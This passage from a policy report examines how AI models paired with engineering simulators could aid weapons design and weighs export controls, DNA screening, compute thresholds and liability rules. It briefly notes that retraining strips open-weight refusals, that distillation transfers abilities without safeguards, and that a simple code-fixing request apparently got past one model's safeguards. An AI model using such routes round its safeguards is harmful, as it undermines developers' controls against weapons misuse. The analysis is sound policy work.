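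Anthropic explains what this means in version 3.4. A well-resourced team would have to be able to use the model to complete the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, when the same job would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The threshold for known weapons did not change and applies to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The novel-weapons threshold now requires a more capable model, but Anthropic also lowered the harm required, from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse.

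Anthropic said it made the change to follow more closely the threat it is concerned about. The company called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a site that tracks such documents. That understates the change, because an assistant can help a specialist a great deal without being able to replace one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now describes its own models this way. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that they may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. It isn't certain that they would have met the old threshold, which set a higher bar for harm.

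The change has had less practical effect than its wording suggests. Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 to be below the novel-weapons threshold but still gave it broader biological safeguards than Opus 5, including limits on dual-use research. The change makes the threshold harder to test, though, because it takes other specialists to judge whether a model can replace a leading specialist. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an assessment of the company's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, expresses concern that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for this threshold since at least late May. It recommends enlisting more experts and building automated tests that focus on the main obstacles to making a weapon.

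If Anthropic applied the same wording to engineering, most of today's simulation loops would not meet it, because they help experts significantly but don't replace them. That help may be enough for a group like the Yemen cell, which already had expertise in the hardware.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures binds a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer has no account to monitor or close, and the user can leave out a classifier because it is a separate program. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it. A licence can forbid weapons work, but the developer can't see whether anyone obeys it. If a serious problem appears after release, the developer can't recall the copies.

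Researchers have tried to build protection into a model's weights, with mixed results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined methods meant to survive retraining and found that protections that had looked durable often failed after small changes to the test details. A promising result under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence that a protection would stop a determined user.

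Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and resisted retraining on as much as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier protections had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information included in a request, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other defences.

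Filtering training data is less promising for engineering because it works by withholding facts, and a model that tests designs in a simulator can get many of the facts it needs from the simulator. A developer could remove documents about particular weapons, but mechanics and control theory also help with weapons, and removing those would ruin the model for ordinary engineers.

Safeguards on hosted models can also fail to carry over when another company uses distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says Alibaba carried out more than 151 million unauthorised exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used them to train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. In Anthropic's own research, distillation could pass on dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards, even when the copied answers contained little about dangerous subjects.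 Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, but the safety concern applies whoever does the copying.

Anthropic calls for urgent research on safer open-weight models and warns against relying on their current lag for protection. Until that research produces stronger safeguards, a developer's main decision is whether to release the weights. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained one of them to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and computer-security tasks, and found that it still trailed the company's own o3 model. The same approach could work for engineering, using harmless design problems and several simulators. Testing the model without retraining it would not be enough, because the first landing designs from Simonds's small rocket model did not show how good it would become.

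## Can simulators, parts and materials be restricted?

The developer of an open-weight model can't control what people do with it on their own computers. But those people still need a simulator, as well as parts and materials to build anything. Governments were restricting exports of all three long before language models existed. Their controls on simulators are fairly narrow, because broader ones would also restrict software that ordinary engineers use every day.

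### How export lists treat simulation software

The best-known rules for missiles come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which started in 1987. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes it as an informal, non-treaty association of governments. Its 35 members agree on a common list of controlled items, and each enforces the list through national law. China is not a member but has agreed to apply the regime's guidelines.

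That list is the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). It covers software "specially designed for modelling, simulation, or design integration" of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, and of certain subsystems such as rocket stages. Two other parts of the text narrow this entry considerably:

- Software counts as "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. A program that models the airflow around any object doesn't qualify, even if a missile designer would find it useful.
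- The annex exempts mass-market software and software that anyone may pass on freely. A note limits this exemption to general-purpose products, so a missile simulator might still count as controlled after someone posts it online, but by then the control would achieve little.

RocketPy, the simulator in Simonds's experiment, is free, public and useful for student rockets, so it almost certainly falls outside the entry.

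The regime is stricter about physical testing than about simulation:

| Item | When the regime controls it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation software | If its makers specially designed it for the listed systems | General-purpose simulators stay free |
| Software that works out a missile's path from recorded flight data | If its makers specially designed or modified it for the listed systems | Also covers general programs that someone has adapted |
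| Wind tunnels, engine test stands and vibration equipment | If it is usable for the listed systems and meets set performance levels | Covers general-purpose equipment too |

This difference is quite useful for restricting simulation feedback loops, because a group that can't test its designs has no good way to find its simulator's mistakes.

The rules may also cover a loop's output. The annex defines controlled technology to include engineering designs and algorithms needed to develop a listed item. Emailing a missile design abroad could therefore require a licence, even if an AI produced it. But the rules govern transfers, so they don't stop anyone from producing a design and using it in their own country.

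The *Munitions List* (2022) of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group of governments, covers conventional arms in 22 items. The EU's *List of Defence-Related Products* uses the same numbering, and its item 21 includes software specially designed for modelling, simulating or evaluating military weapon systems. It also includes software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This second entry omits the words "specially designed", so it may cover more software.

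Neither group's list is binding by itself. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) turns the dual-use controls of both groups, and of three other agreements, into law in every EU member state, but with a delay. The November 2025 version relied on a Wassenaar text from December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Eleven months is tolerable for machine tools, but AI models can change a great deal in that time.

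#### American rules and licensed codes

The US Commerce Department has its own control list. According to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, items that fall under the department's export rules but aren't on the list get the label EAR99. Exporters can send most of these to most countries without a licence.

The nuclear category has an entry called "Specific Software", which covers programs that calculate how neutrons, radiation and fluids behave, whatever the user wants them for. *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the list, marks the entry as controlled for anti-terrorism and regional-stability reasons. The entry is much broader than the missile regime's wording, but the control is much weaker and mainly affects exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries. A strict version would affect carmakers and hospitals, which use the same kinds of calculation.

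American exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted program if they know that the buyer will use it for nuclear weapons or certain missiles. This rule suits dual-use software better than a list does, but it depends on the seller knowing the buyer's purpose. AI developers have the same problem knowing what their users intend.

Distributors of sensitive scientific codes usually license each user. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee runs a centre that distributes radiation-simulation codes and requires applicants to identify themselves and agree not to pass on the software. Lawrence Livermore restricts its own codes in a similar way, though its restrictions can be tighter. Through licensing, a laboratory knows who has a copy but little about what they do with it, and anyone who obtains a leaked copy can use it just as well.

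### What happened with chip-design software

Chip-design software is a useful test of these controls because it includes simulators, is extremely hard to write and comes mainly from three companies: Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told them that they needed licences to sell it to China. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, during trade negotiations. The episode showed that a government can restrict important design software within days, at least when so few companies supply it. But a government can also give up such a restriction in return for trade concessions, which is a weakness in a safeguard that has to last for years.

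Later that July, the US Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export rules and to pay more than $140 million. Between 2015 and 2021, the company had supplied chip-design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. The Commerce Department had restricted exports to the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions.

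A penalty that large gives other companies a good reason to check their customers. But it came four years after the last sale, too late to undo what the university had already learned or designed. Prosecutors could also investigate an American company with staff, bank accounts and sales records, while they would have no sales to trace if a volunteer project gave its simulator away.

Missile simulation software has long had many suppliers. *Modeling and Design Software*, a chapter in an old handbook on the Missile Technology Control Regime, lists 18 countries where companies already produced it, including China and Israel, neither of which belongs to the regime.

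### Newer proposals

Biologists have gone furthest with alternatives to export lists. Biological design tools are programs that predict how proteins and other molecules behave or propose new ones, so they can serve as the simulator in a design loop. They used to be hard for non-specialists to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can manage the first steps of using them, which could reduce the expertise required. It called for separate tests of how well agents can then design things.

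#### Checking who gets the tool

One idea was to make the tools block AI agents. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested such safeguards in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* and found them ineffective against today's agents. Managed access might do better because it checks people before they get the tool. It would still depend on verified users not sharing their access, and it can't cover tools that are already public.

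RAND, which published both studies, has also examined possible safeguards. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, published in September 2025, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) judged that practical steps against AI-enabled biological threats were underdeveloped and prioritized seven strategies. Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, describes a RAND report from August 2026 that recommends nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets and making it harder to obtain the materials for a weapon.

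Steph Guerra, the lead author of the August report, told Owens that drug companies already keep many of their tools and data to themselves, and that she worries more about open-source tools and data from universities and research institutes. The policy is harder to carry out at universities because a company has lawyers and customer records, while a university laboratory may have one graduate student looking after a download page.

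#### Tiers for data

Guerra suggests investing heavily in biological data but giving only legitimate scientists access to the datasets most open to misuse. Owens notes that restricting public data could slow research.

The same approach may suit engineering better than restricting simulators, because trial results, like chemical measurements, are much harder to recreate than software. A government could leave the general program public and limit access to any unpublished measurements that make it accurate for weapons.

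#### Versions that do less

Developers can also publish a reduced version. Livermore's industry version of ALE3D, for example, gives more people access to a sensitive code without giving everyone the full program. Evo 2, a public AI model, was trained on DNA data that excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

A reduced version of a simulator keeps most of its value for ordinary users, who rarely need the part that was removed. The restriction protects best when that part is data, since a determined user can put back a part that is only a published equation.

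#### Logs kept by simulation services

Many engineers rent simulation software that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier could keep records of unusual projects, much as an AI developer monitors accounts, and it might have better evidence than the AI developer. A user can tell a language model that a missile part belongs to a weather rocket, but has to give the simulator the part's real shape, speed and load to get a useful answer.

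Logging simulations may not reveal whether a part is meant for a weapon, even if the logged values are accurate, because a weather rocket and a weapon can put similar loads on the same bracket. Customers would also worry about their trade secrets, and anyone who wanted to avoid logging could use offline software. Logging would probably be most useful for specialised simulations that need more computing power than a small group can buy.

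### What the builders of design agents propose

Several teams that build design agents discuss misuse in their papers. They disagree about who should prevent it:

| Paper | Misuse it mentions | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| *LENSDESIGNER* | Parts for surveillance or specialised weapons | Safety training in the underlying language model |
| Teneggi and colleagues | Harmful molecules | Expert review of unusual requests or designs |
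| Zhang and colleagues | Parts for harmful systems such as autonomous weapons | Refusals by the agent, possibly in its planning module |

*LENSDESIGNER* leaves the problem to the model's developer, but its results show that the developer might be able to do little about it. In one set-up, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters ran on the researchers' computer, using a gaming graphics card. With the team's tools and design library, it succeeded on 70–76% of the lens-design tasks, depending on difficulty. With prompts alone, it managed 17–21%. The best hosted model reached 80–88% with the same tools. Most of the ability therefore came from the tools and library, which the researchers could have restricted themselves.

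Teneggi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta*, connected language models to Rosetta, a respected but difficult program for designing proteins, partly to open it to non-experts. In a test of one type of instruction, the best model wrote it correctly about 70% of the time in Rosetta's own format. After the team simplified the format, every model they tested, including small ones, was correct at least 98% of the time. This helps biologists, but it also removes a barrier that kept untrained people out.

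Expert review is sensible, especially as the team also worries that the agent could confidently give beginners a wrong design. But someone has to pay the experts and decide what counts as unusual. Review would be feasible for a hosted service, but the team has released its code, and nobody can review what people do with a copy on their own computers.

Zhang and colleagues propose a planning module that turns a user's goal into steps for their simulation system. Because it processes the whole project, it is better placed to detect a dangerous one than a filter that checks one request at a time. But their code is also public, so users can change the module.

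*Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) identifies human engineers as a safeguard, which the three teams don't discuss. Engineers can refuse to work on something unethical or report it, so a company or government that replaces them with software loses people who might have objected. The paper also suggests that registering inventions could become more important for security as more people become able to invent. As with secret patents, though, registration would mostly reach people willing to come forward.

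### Would restricting simulators work?

Simulators for general engineering probably can't be restricted. Thousands of people already have copies of the main open-source ones, and no government can recall them. These programs are also good enough for design agents. Zhang and colleagues tested their system on 92 engineering problems, 45 of which needed MATLAB, a commercial package. With GPT-5.2, it scored 15 points higher than an agent that only wrote and ran code on the MATLAB problems, and 16 points higher across all 92, many of which used open-source simulators.

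Capable models can also write simple simulators, as even Cai and colleagues' small models did. The Yemen cell already had its offline toolkit, so a new restriction on simulators would not have affected it.

A restriction can still make a loop less reliable by forcing people to use a worse simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the errors of a laboratory's code vary a quarter as much as the designs' true performance, and that the errors of a homemade code vary just as much as the performance. The earlier formula implies that about 94% of the winning design's lead would be real with the laboratory's code, but only half with the homemade one. A difference like this matters most when physical tests are expensive.

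Göpfert and colleagues accept that governments may regulate access to automated design systems, but call the effectiveness of such regulation "questionable". They add that engineering courses and research already depend on expensive test equipment and simulation software. Identity checks and licence fees would inconvenience large companies and could shut out small colleges. Restrictions might also make ordinary products more dangerous, because engineers use simulators to find weak brackets and overheating batteries before anyone gets hurt.

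The case for restriction is much stronger for a specialised code with few legitimate users, especially if its makers have checked it against secret trials. Such a code is hard to replace, and restricting it inconveniences few people. Laboratories already restrict many of these codes, so the main task is to keep those restrictions in place as AI makes the codes easier to use.

### Controls that still work when design is easy

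A finished design is a file that someone still has to turn into an object. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says the risk in biology comes from combining AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Each is useful by itself, but together they can turn a digital design into something physical. A control on manufacturing can therefore work even if the models and data are freely available.

#### Screening orders for DNA

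Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check the customer if they find a match. This screening is the same whether the sequence came from a textbook, a colleague or an AI.

Screening has two main weaknesses. A customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so the protection depends on how many suppliers take part. New designs are also harder to recognise than known ones. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that screening software had missed some harmful proteins redesigned with AI, and that updated software caught most of them. Suppliers can keep updating their software, but they need to learn about new design methods early, so tool builders have a good reason to work with them before publishing.

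#### Parts and materials

The Missile Technology Control Regime's annex covers propellant ingredients, certain steels and graphites, machines for making missile parts, and test equipment. Customs officers can seize a shipment of these goods, whereas deleting a file may leave other copies in use. Better AI-driven design doesn't help a group make a special steel that it can't buy, although it might help the group find a design that needs less of it.

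Controls are weaker for devices made from common parts. The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to regulate exports of parts when a shipment would allow someone to assemble a conventional weapon. Ordinary motors and circuit boards usually fall outside that rule, and tight controls on them would be impractical because they have so many legitimate buyers. *Activity Report 2025* (2026), from the campaign group Control Arms, describes the group's push for treaty members to pay more attention to parts and components. The treaty's working groups took up the subject in 2026.

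AI can also help people buy parts, as in Anthropic's Russian procurement case. But investigators can trace payments and deliveries even when the design work left no record. Restricting imported components therefore seems a more promising way to slow a group like the Yemen cell than restricting its simulator.

#### Preparing for attacks

Some attempts will get past every control. RAND's list of nine measures therefore includes preparation by public health services as a form of deterrence, on the theory that an attack is less attractive if doctors can detect an outbreak quickly and treat people. Preparation also helps against natural diseases and laboratory accidents, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, by Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, reports on a workshop that considered how such measures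 could fail, what they depend on and who should carry them out.

The same reasoning applies to engineered devices. Airports and power stations can prepare for drone attacks without knowing who designed the drone or which AI model they used. Preparation is less certain to deter attacks, because someone who mainly wants attention may attack even if the damage is likely to be small, but quick detection and repair would still limit the harm.

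## Do AI laws reach small models trained against simulators?

Besides setting export rules, governments have begun to regulate AI models themselves. The main laws so far, in the European Union, California and New York, apply their strictest duties only to the largest models. These laws mostly don't cover a small open-weight model that someone retrains on a simulator's scores, as Simonds did, or the conventional weapons in Anthropic's misuse cases.

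### Why lawmakers use training compute

Ideally, a law would apply to a model based on what it can do, but finding that out takes tests, and developers need to know early whether the law applies. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a much simpler measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities, but the most suitable one at present.

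In the findings at the start of their 2025 law, SB 53, California's legislators also said they meant to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

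The resulting lines are far apart:

- Above 10²³ operations, the EU normally treats a model that can produce language, images or video as a general-purpose model. Its developer has to document it and respect copyright.
- Above 10²⁵, the EU presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer also has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.
- Above 10²⁶, the model is a "frontier model" in California and New York. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it.

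### The arithmetic for the rocket model

The Commission gives a standard approximation for language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to adjust the weights.

Simonds names the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but doesn't give its exact size or how much data it was trained on. The calculation below uses the usual figures of 7.6 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. For the retraining on the altitude task, Simonds ran 50 rounds of 64 designs each, or 3,200 designs. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, which is a guess, the total is 6.4 million tokens.

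| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| Retraining, weight updates only | 6 × 7.6 billion × 6.4 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Retraining, including the work of writing the designs | 8 × 7.6 billion × 6.4 million | 3.9 × 10¹⁷ |

The original training used about eight times the compute of the EU's lowest threshold, but only a twelfth of its systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, would therefore have the EU's lighter duties. If the licence counts as free and open-source, those duties amount to little more than a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, neither of which has much to do with weapons.

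California and New York count the compute used for later reinforcement learning toward a model's total. The retraining used about one two-millionth as much compute as the original training, so it barely changes the total.

The guess about answer length hardly matters, because answers ten times as long would bring the retraining to only 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The landing task took 84 rounds instead of 50, which raises the estimate by about two-thirds. A different method gives a similarly small figure for Ding and Do's neutron-guide model, which trained for about three and a half hours on one chip. If that chip matched the fastest in the Commission's worked examples and ran at half its peak speed, the run used at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

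At the same speed, the rocket retraining would take about 13 minutes of chip time. Real reinforcement learning is less efficient, and the simulations take time too. Even so, a compute threshold low enough to cover this retraining would also cover many student projects.

### When does someone who retrains a model become responsible for it?

The EU has a separate test for people who modify somebody else's model. In the Commission's view, they become its legal provider, with a provider's duties, if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

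A third of Qwen 2.5 7B's original training compute is 2.7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 700,000 times what the rocket retraining used. Someone would have to train the model on more than two billion rocket designs to reach that amount. A person who can't find out or estimate the original figure may use a third of 10²³ operations instead, which is still more than 80,000 times what the retraining used.

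The Commission deliberately set the threshold this high. A spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that many European businesses adapt existing models and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". According to the guidelines, few modifications may meet the threshold today.

The rule works if a large change in ability takes a large amount of compute. That is a reasonable assumption for general ability, but it doesn't always hold for a narrow skill. In the rocket experiment, the average landing score rose from 2 to 94 without a large amount of compute. The one-third figure is only an indication, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore in principle argue that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's capabilities, but it would first have to know that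 the model existed.

Even a modification above the compute threshold might not trigger the duties, because they apply to people who place a model on the EU market. A company that sells a retrained model does this, but a group that keeps one on its own computers to design a weapon generally doesn't, however much compute it uses.

Two details of the Commission's guidelines also matter for simulation loops. Developers who distill a larger model into a small one have to count the compute used to produce the larger model's answers if those answers aren't public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore gain a lot from one that took far more compute to train and still stay below the compute threshold. Neural networks that serve as simulators can also fall outside the general-purpose category. The guidelines give the example of a model trained only to predict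 weather or physical systems, which isn't a general-purpose model even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk when its training compute is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but this power is an awkward fit for a small, dangerous model that is excellent at one engineering task and mediocre at everything else. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

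The gap in these laws is much narrower for loops that use a leading hosted model without retraining it. None of the laws counts the compute a loop uses while it runs, but the model probably already exceeds their compute thresholds, so its developer has duties whatever the customer does with it. Simonds's doubts about compute limits are therefore most justified for small retrained models.

### Which weapons do the rules name?

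Exceeding a compute threshold matters only if the developer must then check for the relevant danger. Most of the rules focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Document | Weapons it names | Legal force | Does it cover a conventional missile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | CBRN | Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act | Only if a developer adds it to the list of risks |
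| California's SB 53 | CBRN | State law | Not by name, and probably not at all |
| New York's RAISE Act | CBRN | State law from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Guidance only | Yes |

The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks and accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry includes making weapons easier to design, so it would cover a simulation loop used for that purpose.

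Conventional weapons appear only indirectly. A list of abilities that could give rise to a systemic risk includes "other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" and the ability to use tools. Developers also have to look for further risks to public security. A careful developer could easily conclude that it should assess missile design, but one that would prefer not to test for it could point out that missiles aren't among the four required risks.

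The two American laws leave less room. They share a definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, but only if a frontier model did one of three things:

- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
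- escaped the control of its developer or user

A guided rocket that killed 60 people wouldn't qualify just because a model had helped engineers design it. The second item might apply if a frontier model itself steered a weapon without supervision. The Russian drone team's case doesn't fit that description because the team used Claude to write its software, not to fly the drones.

Both laws also have exclusions that would cause arguments about simulation loops. They don't count information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This would exclude a textbook method, but probably not a design that a loop had worked out for the first time. The laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". A simulator is other software, and a developer could argue that it contributed more to the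 design than the model did. To assess that argument, a court would need a comparison between a simulator with a language model and the same simulator with an ordinary optimiser, which most experiments so far have not included.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws are mainly transparency laws. A developer must publish its own thresholds and keep to them, but the state doesn't set them. If a company's framework leaves out conventional weapons, as the major developers' frameworks mostly do, neither law requires the company to add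 them.

California will review its definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review could raise or lower the compute threshold, but its purpose is to keep the law focused on frontier models, so it isn't designed to extend the law to small ones.

#### China's framework

China's framework is the only one of the four that names missiles. Version 2.0 warns of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" and calls on developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). The first version had a similar rule on training data, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024).

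Version 2.0 grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, rather than by compute. Grading by use suits simulation loops better than a compute threshold does, because a small model designing missile parts would rank as a serious risk. The framework also warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, which is close to the problem here. But Sheehan and Singer find its answer to the risks of open models unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that someone should assess inherited security flaws more thoroughly. Keeping missile data out of training would also do little to stop a model from getting results from a simulator.

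The framework isn't binding, although Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. A newer version came out in September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that it updates the list of risks, so the wording on missiles is best read as China's position in 2025. The standards committee TC260 says in the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The document also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, a topic that is at least relevant to simulation loops.

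### What the US government did in 2026

The federal government has no general law like California's. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The future of both state laws is therefore uncertain.

In June 2026, another executive order called for the voluntary testing framework, which would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency later took a key role in the framework. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, argues that the result works like a licensing system in practice.

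One reason is that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Michael Aaron Cody recounts in Foreign Policy In Focus. It restored them on 1 July, after agreeing to extra safeguards.

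The government was worried about computer security because someone had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Cody points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed available, and he concludes that the order did little for national security. He argues that governments can't embargo mathematics that is already public.

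Cody's argument is convincing for open-weight models and for abilities that several companies already sell, but less so for hosted models in general. The order took two of the most capable models in the world out of use, which no government could do to Qwen 2.5 7B. It also shows that officials can act on a model's abilities without a compute threshold. But Anthropic's customers could not have foreseen the decision, and Cody considers the evidence for it far too thin. He wants a defined standard of evidence for any future restriction of this kind, which seems sensible whatever one thinks of this case.

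### What could replace a compute line?

#### Testing what models can do

A capability rule would apply once a model reached a certain level in a test. The Commission says it may use such tests in future to decide which models count as general-purpose. For small models trained against simulators, the main difficulty is deciding which model to test, because someone who retrains a model to design weapons won't submit it for testing.

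The alternative is to retrain the original model as part of testing it before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Retraining needs so little compute that the main expense would be good simulators and scores that a model can't cheat.

However, if almost any decent small model can learn a design task from a good simulator, all such models will fail the test, and regulators will learn more about the simulator than about the models. A more useful test might measure how many simulations a model needs to reach a given standard. In a field where each run takes a day on expensive computers, a model that needs 300 runs helps much more than one that needs 3,000.

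Another risk is that a law's wording covers legitimate work. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", but the definition also covered legitimate security testing. According to Cody, opposition from researchers and industry forced the Commerce Department to withdraw its proposed rule. A definition of "weapons design capability" could similarly include the ability to design a parcel-delivery drone.

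#### Duties on deployers

Deployers are organisations that put a model to use, for example by combining it with a simulator and selling the result as a design service. New York's law doesn't regulate them as a separate group, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. There is a good case for regulating them separately, because the company that runs a design service can see the brief, the simulator and the results together, while the model's developer may see only numbers. A law could require such companies to check who their customers are, keep records for a limited time and report projects that look like weapons work.

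The duties would apply regardless of the model's size, which is their main advantage over a compute threshold. A service built on a 7-billion-parameter model would have the same duties as one built on GPT-6. The law could cover only services that offer outsiders specialised simulations, such as simulations of high-speed flight, to avoid burdening firms that design ordinary parts like brackets.

But someone who runs a loop at home is both deployer and user, and is unlikely to report themselves. Duties on deployers would therefore mostly affect people who want a ready-made service. The duties would still be of some use, because a finished loop does the part of the work that beginners do worst.

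#### Liability for use

The law can also hold people responsible for what they do, whatever model they use. Making a missile without permission is already a crime in most countries, whether the design came from an AI or a library. Such laws don't have to define which models are dangerous, don't go out of date as models improve, and don't restrict harmless uses.

Their weakness is that courts usually act after someone has built or fired a weapon. Punishment also deters only people who expect to be caught, and members of a militant cell in northern Yemen are unlikely to face a judge in New York.

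Civil liability, which makes those who cause harm pay for it, could have more effect on companies. A firm that sells a design service has a reason to vet its customers if it might have to compensate victims, and its insurer would probably require vetting. The RAISE Act does little to encourage this because it gives victims no new right to sue and lets developers argue that someone else was responsible, though it leaves existing rights in place.

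With a retrained open-weight model, that argument would often succeed. Suppose that a company releases a model, a university publishes a simulator, a hobbyist uses the simulator to retrain the model and puts the result online, and a stranger uses it to design a weapon. The stranger is clearly at fault but may have no money, which leaves the company as the defendant who could pay. But its model couldn't have designed the weapon until the hobbyist retrained it. Making the company pay anyway would discourage it from releasing weights to anyone, including the engineers who make up nearly all of its users. A narrower rule would hold it liable only if it had skipped a reasonable test before release, and courts could apply that rule much more consistently once regulators had agreed on what the test should include.
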